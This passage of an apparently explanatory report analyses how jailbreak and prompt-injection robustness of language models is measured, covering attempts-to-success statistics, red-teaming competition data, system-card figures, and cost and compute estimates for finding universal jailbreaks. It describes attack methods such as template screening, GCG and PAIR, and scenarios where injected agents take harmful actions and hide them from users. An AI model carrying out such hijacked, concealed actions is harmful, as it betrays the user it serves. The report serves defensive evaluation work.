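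Even without any learning, attempts may not be independent if the tester draws several replies to the same altered prompt. Suppose half of all alterations never work and the other half work 20% of the time, so that the average is 10%. Ten fresh alterations have a 65% chance of at least one success. Ten replies to a single alteration have a 45% chance, because half the time the tester has picked one that never works. Biroli models the two kinds of repetition separately for this reason. In his fits, extra replies to the same alteration helped about as much as new alterations only while the extra replies were few.

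### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

A count that stops at the first success also hides how often the successful prompt would work again. A tester might find two prompts after 30 attempts each, one that works 80% of the time and one that works 5%. The counts are the same, but only the first prompt is much use to anyone who copies it.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the probability that all k attempts succeed is p^k. With p = 0.8 and k = 10, at least one success is practically certain, but the chance that all ten succeed is only 11%. Averaged over many requests, the probability of succeeding every time depends mainly on the easiest requests when k is large. The hardest requests limit how fast the average probability of at least one success approaches 100%. At least one success is enough for an attacker who can keep trying and can recognize a good answer,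 but someone who wants to publish or sell a prompt that others can rely on needs it to work every time.

*The Great Pretender*, by Qualcomm researchers Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), applies the stricter standard to four automated attacks on five open-weight models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Two versions of Meta's Llama Guard classifier served as judges. When the researchers required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one, success rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points in all eleven combinations they tested. The rate for PAIR fell from 96% to 80%. The attacks kept the same order, with PAIR ahead of TAP and TAP ahead of Best-of-N.

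The drop in success rates came entirely from judges that gave different verdicts on the same reply. When the researchers set the judges' temperature to zero, which made each judge's verdict on a given reply consistent, the success rates no longer fell. The share of Crescendo prompts that passed all ten checks was 32% with the judge's temperature at 1 and 86% at zero. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that a single verdict is unreliable when the judge's verdicts vary at random, but it provides little evidence about how often a jailbreak prompt would work on a second try against the target.

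The researchers also varied how strictly the attacks chose their prompts. When an attack accepted a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts instead of one, the share of prompts that later passed all ten checks rose by 12 to 30 percentage points. Two papers could therefore report very different rates for the same attack because one search stopped at the first lucky verdict. Some comparisons used only ten prompts, so one changed result moved the rate by ten points. The researchers did not attack commercial models because that would probably have violated the providers' terms.

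Researchers sent 20 harmless prompts to two commercial models, ten times each at temperature zero. Pairs of replies to the same prompt were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6. So repeating a prompt to a commercial model can amount to a new attempt even at temperature zero.

### Curves that cross

The curve of success within k attempts keeps most of the information that is lost in the mean. The comparison of Models A and B below assumes that the tester picks a request at random.

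| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate per attempt | 10% | 45% |
| Mean attempts | 10 | 101.8 |
| Median attempts | 7 | 2 |
| Success within 10 attempts | 65% | 90% |
| Success within 50 attempts | 99.5% | 90.5% |
| Success within 1,000 attempts | 100% | 96% |
| Still unbroken after 100 attempts | under 0.01% | 9% |

Model A is safer against an attacker who can make up to 22 attempts. From the 23rd attempt on, Model B is safer.

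The mean reflects how much work it would take to break every request on the list, which few attackers want to know. The median describes a typical search, but it would be the same whether Model B's hard request took a thousand attempts or a million. The share still unbroken shows that Model B resists some requests, but only up to a stated limit, and it doesn't distinguish requests broken on the first attempt from those broken on the hundredth.

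Curves for real models cross too. Feng and colleagues' fitted values for the random-letters attack, with the HarmBench classifier as judge, imply that an average attempt succeeds about 15% of the time against GPT-4.1-mini and 5% against Llama-3.1-8B. The median search takes roughly 10 attempts for GPT-4.1-mini and 20 for Llama. But after 1,000 attempts, the attack had succeeded on 97.6% of requests against Llama and only 92.6% against GPT-4.1-mini. The fitted curves cross at around 50 attempts. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the two models had almost the same success rate after 1,000 attempts, so where the curves cross also depends on the judge. The mean number of attempts can't be used to decide which model is harder to break, because it is infinite for both under the fitted distributions.

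An evaluator who needs a single number can instead report how many attempts it takes to break a given share τ of requests, which Feng and colleagues call Budget@τ. This number stays finite even when the mean is infinite, as long as the share of unbreakable requests is less than 1 − τ. From 200 attempts per request, they predicted that the random-letters attack would need 466 attempts to break 95% of requests against Llama, and the true number was 484. For another attack on the same model, they predicted 382 and the true number was 320. Reporting Budget@τ at two shares, such as 50% and 95%, would be enough to show that Model B is easy to break on most requests and very hard to break on a few.

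## What do published leaderboards and system cards report?

Some of the largest public records of attempts come from competitions where organizers pay people to break AI models and log every attempt. The published result is usually a success rate per attempt. Anthropic's documents on its own models also report the success rate within k attempts, while other leaderboards report how many prompts from a fixed list succeed.

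### Competitions

In March and April 2025, Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a month-long challenge in which thousands of people attacked 22 code-named AI agents. Participants tried to make the agents do any of 44 forbidden things, such as revealing a secret or misusing a tool. Some required a jailbreak typed into the chat, and others required a prompt injection hidden in data that the agent's tools returned. Gray Swan (2025) counted about 1.8 million attempts, each a single chat, and 62,000 successes.

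Gray Swan divided each model's successes by its chats. Dividing the other way round gives the number of attempts per success. These are five of the 22 models, all of them now old:

| Model | Successes | Chats | Success rate per attempt | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 1,613 | 110,089 | 1.47% (lowest) | 68 |
| GPT-4o | 2,415 | 100,109 | 2.41% | 41 |
| o3 | 349 | 13,958 | 2.50% | 40 |
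| Grok 2 | 3,470 | 83,715 | 4.15% | 24 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4,951 | 76,228 | 6.49% (highest) | 15 |

Participants broke every model many times on every behaviour, so the models can be ranked only by how often attempts succeeded, and some of those rates are close. OpenAI's o3 was added late and has only 349 successes, which gives its rate a 95% range of about 2.2% to 2.8%. That range includes the rates of every model from fourth place to eighth. The true range is probably wider, because attempts by the same person aren't independent.

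The last column pools 44 behaviours and depends on where participants chose to spend their time, so it is also not the expected number of attempts at a given behaviour. Gray Swan ranked participants by "unique breaks", and the top five all finished on 924. Since 924 is 44 × 21, they had probably run out of combinations of model and behaviour that counted. A participant who gains nothing from breaking the same combination twice will move on to one they haven't broken. Attempts then concentrate on the hard combinations, which makes the success rate lower than if everyone had spread their attempts evenly.

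The next large competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, covered only prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants attacked 13 models over three weeks. Each scenario serves as a request and fixes the user's innocent task, where the attacker may plant text, and which harmful action counts as a success. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker has to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

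In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid what had happened in its final reply. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the reply for concealment. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those also passed the concealment check, which gives its published success rate of 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, the published rate was 0.5% and the share passing the concealment check was 23.7%, so it must have carried out the action in roughly 2% of attempts. Attacks succeeded about 17 times as often against Gemini as against Opus under the full rule, but only about 8 times as often if the harmful action alone counts.

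Accounts of the arena give different totals for the number of attempts. The exact count is 271,588 chats, after the organizers removed identical attacks on the same model and scenario. The paper's abstract rounds this to 272,000. The blog post by Dziemian (2026), *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, gives "272,000+", which is slightly too high. The paper's introduction gives "240K+" without explanation. The exact count is the most suitable total because the paper defines its success rates as successes divided by chats.

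A bigger difference is between chats and submissions. Participants could try an attack in a chat, read the agent's reply, and then decide whether to submit it for a verdict. They made 67,634 submissions, of which 8,648 succeeded, or about one success per 8 submissions and one per 31 chats. The published rates are calculated per chat, so an attempt that nobody submitted counts as a failure even if the judges would have passed it.

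If each chat counts as one attempt, the published rates work out to about 200 attempts per success for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the final results, participants succeeded against Gemini in all 37 scenarios but against Opus in only 13, so the Opus figure is an average over scenarios with successes and scenarios with none. If participants had spread their 12,000 attempts on Opus evenly across the scenarios, they would have needed about 70 attempts per success in those 13 and made more than 320 attempts in each of the other 24 without succeeding.

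The total number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. Dziemian takes this to mean that more effort always produced more breaks. That fairly describes the whole competition, but it doesn't show that the chance of success was constant within a scenario, because participants moved between scenarios and reused what worked. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models. The organizers had removed only exact duplicates, so every reworded copy could count as a new success.

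Participants also had an easier task than most real attackers because they saw the whole conversation in advance and knew which action they had to trigger.

### Success within k attempts

The competitions also supply attacks for later tests. Gray Swan, government institutes and several AI developers built a benchmark from a further round with 28 new scenarios. They kept 1,130 attacks that worked well across different models, and evaluators now run this fixed set against each new model.

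Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a document about the model's tests and risks, reports an attacker's chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. The chance was 2.0% for Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. It was 2.6% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 5.9% for its Sonnet 5. Meta's Muse Spark, at 16.5%, was the most resistant model from another company. The rates for the three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 were 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna.

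Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards. It tested the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards, so the test conditions didn't obviously favour Claude. In the card, Anthropic also warns against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro directly with the rest. Participants had attacked that model while developing the attacks, so some of the 1,130 may work unusually well against it.

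These percentages are for attacks that had already succeeded at least once, which work far more often than a typical attempt in a competition. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the arena against all the models. The success rate was 45% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 8.5% in the competition, and 2.5% against Claude Opus 4.5, compared with 0.5%. Even so, many attacks failed when rerun against the model they had originally broken.

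Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt-injection test it includes.

The 15-attempt figures for GPT-5.6 come from Anthropic and the 2.3% quoted earlier for Gemini 4 Argon comes from Gray Swan, not from the models' developers. When the system card for Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026, the technology site VentureBeat described Anthropic as the only developer publishing such numbers. A later VentureBeat comparison of safety documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta found that they differed in too many ways for quick comparisons to be reliable.

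### From a percentage to a number of attempts

It is tempting to turn "2.0% within 15 attempts" into an expected number of attempts. If every scenario is equally hard and every attempt has the same chance of success, p, then

1 − (1 − p)^15 = 0.02.

This gives p = 1 − 0.98^(1/15), or about 0.135%, and the expected number of attempts, 1/p, is about 740.

Now suppose that every success comes from a single scenario. For the average over 28 scenarios to be 2%, the attacker must succeed in that one 56% of the time within 15 attempts. The probability of success per attempt, p, is then 1 − 0.44^(1/15), or about 5.3%, so a success takes about 19 attempts on average. The attack never succeeds in the other 27 scenarios, so the mean number of attempts over all 28 is infinite. The figure of 740 attempts is not a useful estimate for any of the 28 scenarios.

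Anthropic also reports the single-attempt success rate, which helps show which case is closer to the truth. If all scenarios were equally hard, this rate would be 0.13%, which rounds to 0.1%. If one scenario accounted for every success, it would be 5.3% / 28, or 0.19%, which rounds to 0.2%. The reported rate is 0.2%, which fits the second case better. This is weak evidence, since 0.2% of 1,130 attacks is only about two successes if Anthropic ran each attack once. But other models show the same pattern, some much more strongly. The table below includes two older results. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards.

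| Model | Success on one attempt | Number of attempts (k) | Success within k if all scenarios were equally hard | Reported success within k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

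Every reported figure is lower than it would be if every attempt had the same chance of success in every scenario, as happens when some scenarios are much harder than others. The gap grows with the number of attempts. For Opus 4.6, equal difficulty would imply an 86% success rate after ten attempts, but the attacker hadn't reached that rate after 200.

The Opus 5 card has more direct evidence from tests with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Shade made 200 attempts at each scenario, and Anthropic published both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios with at least one success. In the computer-use test, where the model operates a graphical interface, 0.54% of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 with extended thinking (a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts). That is about 15 successes, or one per 187 attempts overall. This average doesn't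 describe any single scenario, because all the successes came from one of the 14. Shade needed about 13 attempts per success in that scenario and failed all 200 attempts in each of the others.

The coding test had 40 scenarios. Against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, 7.03% of Shade's attempts succeeded. If the scenarios had been equally hard, all 40 would almost certainly have been broken within 200 attempts, but 17 were not. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, which would imply about 27 broken scenarios if they were equally hard, but Shade broke 13. In both cases, the successes were concentrated in some of the scenarios. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) mentions a similar concentration in Claude Haiku 5.5, where most of the remaining weakness on a Gray Swan benchmark was in graphical computer use.

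Which setting looks safer can depend on which of the two measures is used. In the computer-use test, extended thinking raised the share of successful attempts against Opus 4.8 from 6.21% to 7.14% but lowered the number of broken scenarios from nine to seven. A company's choice between the settings would depend on whether it worries more about how often attacks succeed or about how many kinds of task an attacker can hijack. With only 14 scenarios, neither difference is strong evidence.

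Before Anthropic used Shade to attack the new models in the coding test, Shade had practised on the same 40 scenarios against an earlier set of models. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 itself might have done better.

A third test used attacks by professional testers against agents that use a web browser, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments. Without safeguards, 31.5% of attempts succeeded against Opus 4.8 with extended thinking and 3.70% against Opus 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no attempt against Opus 5 succeeded, a result The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Ten attempts in one environment are unlikely to be independent, so it is safer to count environments than attempts. With no successful attacks in 129 environments, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that at least one of ten such attempts would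 succeed in fewer than about 2.3% of similar environments.

### Fixed lists of prompts

Scale AI's retired leaderboard tried each of 1,000 human-written prompts once, so it doesn't measure how success changes with repeated attempts. Suppose a model breaks the rules on 10 of the 1,000. Its success rate per attempt is 1%, but an attacker may not need 100 attempts. If those ten prompts work every time and the other 990 never do, anyone who copies one of the ten needs a single attempt. If every prompt works 1% of the time, a patient attacker could eventually get an answer to all 1,000. Running the list once can't distinguish these two cases. Running it ten times would, but it would take ten times as many attempts.

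The industry consortium MLCommons reports a "resilience gap", which is the fall in a model's safety score when testers put harmful requests inside known jailbreaks instead of asking plainly. A less safe model can have a smaller gap. For example, a model whose share of safe replies falls from 95% to 85% has a gap of 10 points, while one that falls from 70% to 65% has a gap of only 5, although it gives more unsafe replies both with and without the jailbreaks. The gap also doesn't measure how much further the score would fall if the testers kept trying. FAR.AI tries to estimate that kind of effort in dollars.

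The table below shows what each source counts. The attack set for the two competitions is open, meaning participants wrote whatever they liked.

| Source | Measure | Unit of one attempt | Attacker | Attack set | Success rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan, 2025 agent challenge | Success rate per attempt | Chat | Thousands of participants | Open | Agent shows the forbidden behaviour |
| Dziemian and colleagues, 2026 arena | Success rate per attempt; share of scenarios broken | Chat with one injection | 464 participants | Open | In most scenarios, agent takes the harmful action and its reply hides it |
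| Anthropic, Gray Swan benchmark | Success within 1, 10 and 15 attempts | One injection | Nobody live; attacks come from an earlier competition | 1,130 fixed attacks | At least one of the k attacks works |
| Anthropic, coding and computer-use tests | Success rate per attempt; scenarios broken within 200 attempts | One injection | Shade, an automated attacker | Attacks that Shade generates | Injection succeeds |
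| Anthropic, browser test | Success rate per attempt; scenarios broken within 10 attempts | One injection | Professional testers | Attacks in 129 environments | A program confirms that the injection succeeded |
| Scale AI | Violations in 1,000 prompts | Prompt | Nobody live; people wrote the prompts in advance | 1,000 fixed prompts | Reply breaks the rules |
| MLCommons | Resilience gap | Prompt | Nobody live | Known jailbreaks | Reply is unsafe; the gap compares scores with and without jailbreaks |

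## How is attacker effort turned into a cost?

Researchers compare attacks by converting attempts into a common unit, either dollars or computation, because the same number of attempts can take very different amounts of effort. One attacker may paste ten ready-made prompts into a chat window, while another runs a program that tests more than a hundred changes to a prompt before each of its ten attempts. Models also differ in price, so ten replies from one can cost more than a hundred from another.

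FAR.AI chose dollars. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimate what an attacker would spend to find one universal jailbreak.

### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

FAR.AI's 1,500 templates combine 67 techniques, most adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. More than a hundred million combinations are possible. A program drew 1,000 templates at random, and one experienced tester put together the other 500, favouring techniques they had used successfully before. All 1,500 are static attacks.

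The targets were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5. The requests covered chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks, with 72 requests in each of the five domains. Half asked for technical details without giving a purpose, and half openly stated a harmful purpose.

Trying every template on every request would have taken about 2.2 million attempts across the four models. The researchers therefore tested in three stages and dropped weak templates early, separately for each model and domain.

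| Stage | Requests per domain | Successes needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 24 new ones | 12 |
| 3 | All 72 | 54 (75%) |

The first stage takes little effort and rarely rejects a good template. If attempts are independent, a template that works on 75% of requests passes this stage 97% of the time, while one that works on 10% passes about 0.5% of the time.

The table below counts each template once, even if it was universal in several domains.

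| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random templates | Among 500 expert templates |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Timm and colleagues say that expert guidance produced roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The expert had half as many templates, so the difference per template is larger, about 12-fold for Grok and 26-fold for Gemini.

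The expert seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently, without finding new ones. Across the ten combinations of these two models with the five domains, the weak points ranked almost identically under the random and expert templates (a rank correlation of 0.93). Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive, suggests in The Cognitive Revolution's interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that people are better than automated search at spotting combinations that will work widely. The comparison here involved only one expert.

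Grok and Gemini were weak except in biology, where none of the random templates was universal against any of the four models.

### From spending to a price

The simplest way to price a universal jailbreak is to divide the amount spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This gives about $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Multiplying each price by the number found shows that testing the 1,000 random templates cost about $3,650 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. Gemini's price is 4.8 times Grok's, mainly because the search found 3.5 times as many universal jailbreaks on Grok, and partly because the same templates cost about 1.4 times as much to run on Gemini.

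On Grok, $58 was enough for a template that is universal in at least one domain, but no template was universal in biology. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, overstates this result by describing $58 as enough for an attack that worked in every domain tested.

A real attacker could stop after finding one universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who takes templates from the pool in random order. She first screens each template with 8 attempts at requests in her chosen domain and discards it if fewer than 4 succeed. If it survives, she continues to 103 attempts to confirm that it works at least 75% of the time. She stops at the first template that passes. Her estimated cost is

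price per attempt × attempts per template × templates tried × correction for near-duplicates.

The **price per attempt** is the average cost of the tokens an attempt uses, at the rates the company charges for its API (the interface through which programs send messages to a model).

Each template takes 8 attempts to screen, and those that pass take another 95 to confirm. If 10% pass, the average is 8 + 0.1 × 95 = 17.5 attempts per template, compared with 103 without a screen. The researchers got 103 from a standard sample-size calculation. It is the smallest sample for a test that has a 5% chance of accepting a template with a true success rate of 75% and an 80% chance of accepting one with a true rate of 85%. This confirmation step is part of the attacker model, whereas the last stage of the actual experiment used 72 requests per domain.

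To estimate how many templates an attacker would try, the researchers first estimate the probability that each template would pass both the screen and the confirmation. They then divide the number of templates by the sum of these probabilities. If 50 templates out of 1,000 were certain to pass and the rest certain to fail, the attacker would try about 20. The same reasoning gives 1/p for the expected number of attempts.

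Timm and colleagues correct for near-duplicate templates, since ten working templates may be ten versions of one idea. They measure the overlap between two templates as the share of their combined techniques that appear in both, ignoring any technique that every template uses. A template with techniques A, B and C and one with A, B and D have two of four techniques in common, so their overlap is 0.5. For n equally promising templates with an average overlap of ρ, the correction is 1 + (n − 1)ρ, the same expression that survey statisticians use for similar prompts in a benchmark. It is 1.5 for the two templates above and 10 for ten identical ones.

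To put the factors together, suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of templates survive the screen, 50 out of 1,000 are universal, and the average overlap among those 50 is 0.1. The correction is 1 + 49 × 0.1 = 5.9, and the estimated cost is

$0.05 × 17.5 × 20 × 5.9 = about $103.

The last factor is hard to justify as part of an expected cost. An attacker who picks templates at random and stops at the first success needs about 20, whether or not the other working templates resemble the one she found. She would spend $17.50 on average, not $103. The researchers argue that ten versions of one technique amount to only one weakness. That matters for predicting whether an attacker with different templates would succeed, or how many jailbreaks a single repair would stop, but it doesn't change what this attacker spends on this pool.

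The correction also makes the estimate depend on how many templates the evaluator tests. With 10,000 templates from the same source, about 500 would be universal and the correction would rise to 50.9. The estimated cost would then be about $890, even though a universal jailbreak would be no harder to find.

The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, reports combined totals from the two searches of 448 "distinct" universal jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini. These are distinct templates, but the need for a correction shows that FAR.AI doesn't regard them all as separate weaknesses.

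### How much the assumed attacker matters

Timm and colleagues also estimate the cost for an attacker who doesn't screen templates and runs every one through all 103 attempts. The table omits biology because no universal jailbreak was found in that domain.

| Domain | Grok 4.5, with screening | Grok 4.5, without | Gemini 3.1 Pro, with screening | Gemini 3.1 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 | $3,300 |
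| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 | $2,800 |
| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 | $1,900 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 | $6,200 |

The same Grok data therefore give cost estimates of $58, $102 to $206, or $719 to $954. Screening cuts the cost of the search by a factor of five to seven for Grok and six to eleven for Gemini.

The screen can be simple. With one attempt per template, the median estimate across domains is $129 for Grok and $323 for Gemini, both lower than with eight attempts. With 30 attempts, the estimates rise to $323 and $979 because the attacker spends too much on templates that would never work.

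The ranking of models is the same at every setting the researchers tried. Grok is always the cheapest to jailbreak, followed by Gemini, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol have only lower bounds on their cost. The ranking of domains is less stable. The launch post lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, but in the table it is the most expensive of the four domains. This may be because Grok's cyber jailbreaks were numerous but similar, so correcting for near-duplicates raised the estimate.

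The estimated cost also depends on the test the attacker is assumed to run, and it falls as the threshold for a universal jailbreak rises. Requiring a 90% success rate seems to cost less than requiring 75%, because the sample-size calculation gives about 25 attempts at 90% and 103 at 75%. More reliable jailbreaks are surely not easier to find, so costs calculated with different thresholds shouldn't be compared.

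All these figures cover only API charges, not the labour of collecting 67 techniques and writing software to combine them, or the cost of replacing accounts that companies close. Timm and colleagues say that for attackers without FAR.AI's tools, the figures show relative difficulty but not an actual price.

Someone who wants the answer to one question may not need a universal jailbreak. The researchers also sent each of the 360 requests ten times without any attack. Grok gave at least one harmful answer to 15 of the requests, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol to one each, and Claude Fable 5 to none.

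### What "more than $14,200" means

When no template works, the formula divides by zero, so Timm and colleagues replace the sum of probabilities with 3, following the rule of three. They report with 95% confidence that finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists, would cost an attacker more than $14,200.

That wording treats a limit on the average cost as a minimum. If the expected cost of a search were exactly $14,200, about one in ten attackers would find a working template for $1,500 or less, and half would find one for about $9,800 or less.

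The limit also applies only to templates drawn from the same pool in the same way. A thousand failures show that fewer than about 0.3% of such templates are universal, but the pool has more than a hundred million, so up to 300,000 might still work. An attacker with better methods could have a different expected cost, and one who copies a published jailbreak pays almost nothing to find it. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which it considers more effective against the most robust models but too expensive to run on this scale. According to The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave thinks a determined expert can break the OpenAI and Anthropic models within weeks.

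The same $14,200 limit appears for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in all five domains, and for Grok and Gemini in biology. But the formula includes price per attempt, so models with different prices should have different limits.

The cost of the search on Grok gives a rough check on the $14,200 figure. The first stage of the random search alone took 40,000 attempts, and the whole search cost about $3,650, so an attempt on Grok cost at most about 9 cents. If three templates in 1,000 were universal, an attacker would try about 333 on average to find one. At 103 attempts per template and 9 cents per attempt, that comes to about $3,100. The total would reach $14,200 only if each attempt cost about 41 cents. FAR.AI may have applied one common price to every model, but Timm and colleagues don't explain the figure.

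The limit is also the same with and without screening. It should be lower with screening, because an attacker who screens gives up on most templates after 8 attempts. If almost no template survived the screen, the formula would give about $1,100 instead of $14,200. The published figure therefore looks like a limit for an attacker who doesn't screen. For that attacker, a universal jailbreak of Grok costs $719 to $954, so the proven gap between the models is about 15- to 20-fold. The "more than a hundredfold" gap in FAR.AI's publicity comes from comparing $14,200 with $58, the cost of a search with screening.

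The ranking stays the same after this correction, since even $1,100 is above every estimate for Grok and Gemini with screening. The counts of 63, 18, 0 and 0 support the ranking better because they don't depend on prices.

A more expensive API makes a model look safer by this measure. If a company doubled its prices, the estimated cost of a jailbreak would double without any change to the safeguards. A strict filter can make a model look less safe, because a message blocked before the model starts to reply uses no output tokens, so failed attempts may be cheaper. Anthropic's filters blocked every plain request to Claude Fable 5 in this way. Publishing the number of attempts next to the price would let readers see how much of a difference between two models comes from their safeguards.

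### Measuring effort in computation

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs, instead of using market prices. A language model with N parameters needs roughly 2NL FLOPs to process L tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a reply of 250 tokens, that is 3.5 trillion operations, or 3.5 teraFLOPs. The count doesn't depend on the attacker's hardware or what she pays for it.

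The researchers compared three automated attacks, each limited to ten steps per request:

- JailBroken picks one of eight ready-made templates at random at each step. A step costs one reply from the target and one verdict from the judge.
- PAIR also pays for the second language model that rewrites its prompts.
- GCG adds a string of characters to the request and improves it step by step, using the target's internal parameters. Each step tests 128 possible changes and makes a further calculation worth about three more.

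With a 7-billion-parameter target and a 100-token prompt, one GCG step takes about 183 teraFLOPs before the target starts its reply. This makes it about fifty times as compute-intensive as a JailBroken step, excluding the judge, though the two would be equal in a count of steps.

Ehghaghi and colleagues ran these attacks on small open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 200 requests from HarmBench. They then drew "risk-compute curves", which show the average computation used per request and the share of requests broken at each limit on the number of steps. They summarize each curve by the computation needed to break half of the requests, which they treat as infinite if ten steps aren't enough to do so.

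| Model | Success within 10 steps, GCG | Success within 10 steps, JailBroken | TeraFLOPs to break half, GCG | TeraFLOPs to break half, JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 20.0 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 94% | 399.7 | 22.8 |
| Tulu3, after fine-tuning | 31% | 50% | Not reached | 52.4 |
| Tulu3, final version | 54% | 90% | 503.6 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36% | 86% | Not reached | 21.2 |
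| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 67% | 83% | 189.0 | 24.5 |

The larger Qwen2.5 model takes 20 times as much computation to break with GCG as the smallest one, and 2.8 times as much with JailBroken. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects against attacks that use a lot of computation but does little against those that use less. However, the larger model is about 15 times the size, so each GCG step takes about 15 times the computation. Most of the 20-fold increase would therefore have appeared even if the larger model had been no more resistant. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that the larger model is more resistant.

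Comparisons between models of the same size avoid this difficulty. The four versions of Tulu3 all have 8 billion parameters and come from successive stages of training. The version fine-tuned on example answers was the hardest to break, but later training undid much of that protection. The JailBroken attack's success rate rose from 50% to 67% after training on preferences between answers, and then to 90% after training on tasks with checkable results.

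Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra safety training. PAIR broke 75% of requests within ten steps, compared with 98% for the original, although the original was harder to break at the smallest budgets. Against GCG, the extra training raised the attack's success rate from 36% to 67%. The researchers suggest that this is because the training used attacks in ordinary language, which GCG's strings of characters don't resemble. Its protection also varied by subject. With JailBroken, breaking half of the harassment requests took around five times as much computation as breaking half of the cybercrime requests.

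An attacker can also do the computationally intensive part of the work on a different model. The researchers developed GCG strings on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, where they succeeded on 15% of requests. The success rate rose quickly and then levelled off, so more computation didn't help much.

The totals in teraFLOPs need some caution because they don't seem to match the paper's description of the judge. The judge has 8 billion parameters and, according to the paper, reads at least 1,800 tokens on average, so a single verdict should take about 29 teraFLOPs. Yet several models in the table reach the halfway point with a total below 29 teraFLOPs. Either the totals leave out some of the judge's computation, or its inputs were shorter than stated. The discrepancy matters most for attacks that use little compute on small models, where the judge should account for nearly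 all the computation.

Counting computation also leaves out human work, such as the time people spent writing JailBroken's eight templates.

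## When can the figures for two models be compared?

Two evaluators can both count attempts, or both count dollars, and still measure different things, so a common unit doesn't by itself make their figures comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives two conditions that are together sufficient for comparing attack success rates. The figures must estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each figure must measure its quantity accurately.

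They explain the first condition with a medical trial. The share of patients alive two years after a new treatment can't fairly be compared with the share alive three years after the standard one. Enrolling more patients would make both percentages more precise, but they would still measure survival over different periods. In a jailbreak test, what a figure estimates depends on what counts as success, which requests the evaluator cares about, what the attacker can do, and how the evaluator combines several attempts at a request into one result.

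Published figures often match in only some of these respects. Anthropic reported a 2.0% attack success rate within 15 attempts for Claude Opus 5, and Gray Swan reported 2.3% within 15 attempts for Gemini 4 Argon. Before ranking the two models, a reader would need to know whether the testers used the same attacks, scenarios and success rule, and whether either test had extra safeguards active.

### Unequal numbers of attempts

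Most of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples compare attacks, but the same mistakes can distort a comparison of models. In one of the attack comparisons, Huang and colleagues (2023) tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat. Their own method, Generation Exploitation, leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how the model picks its words. It had a success rate of 0.89, compared with 0.31 for GCG, which adds an optimized string of characters to the request.

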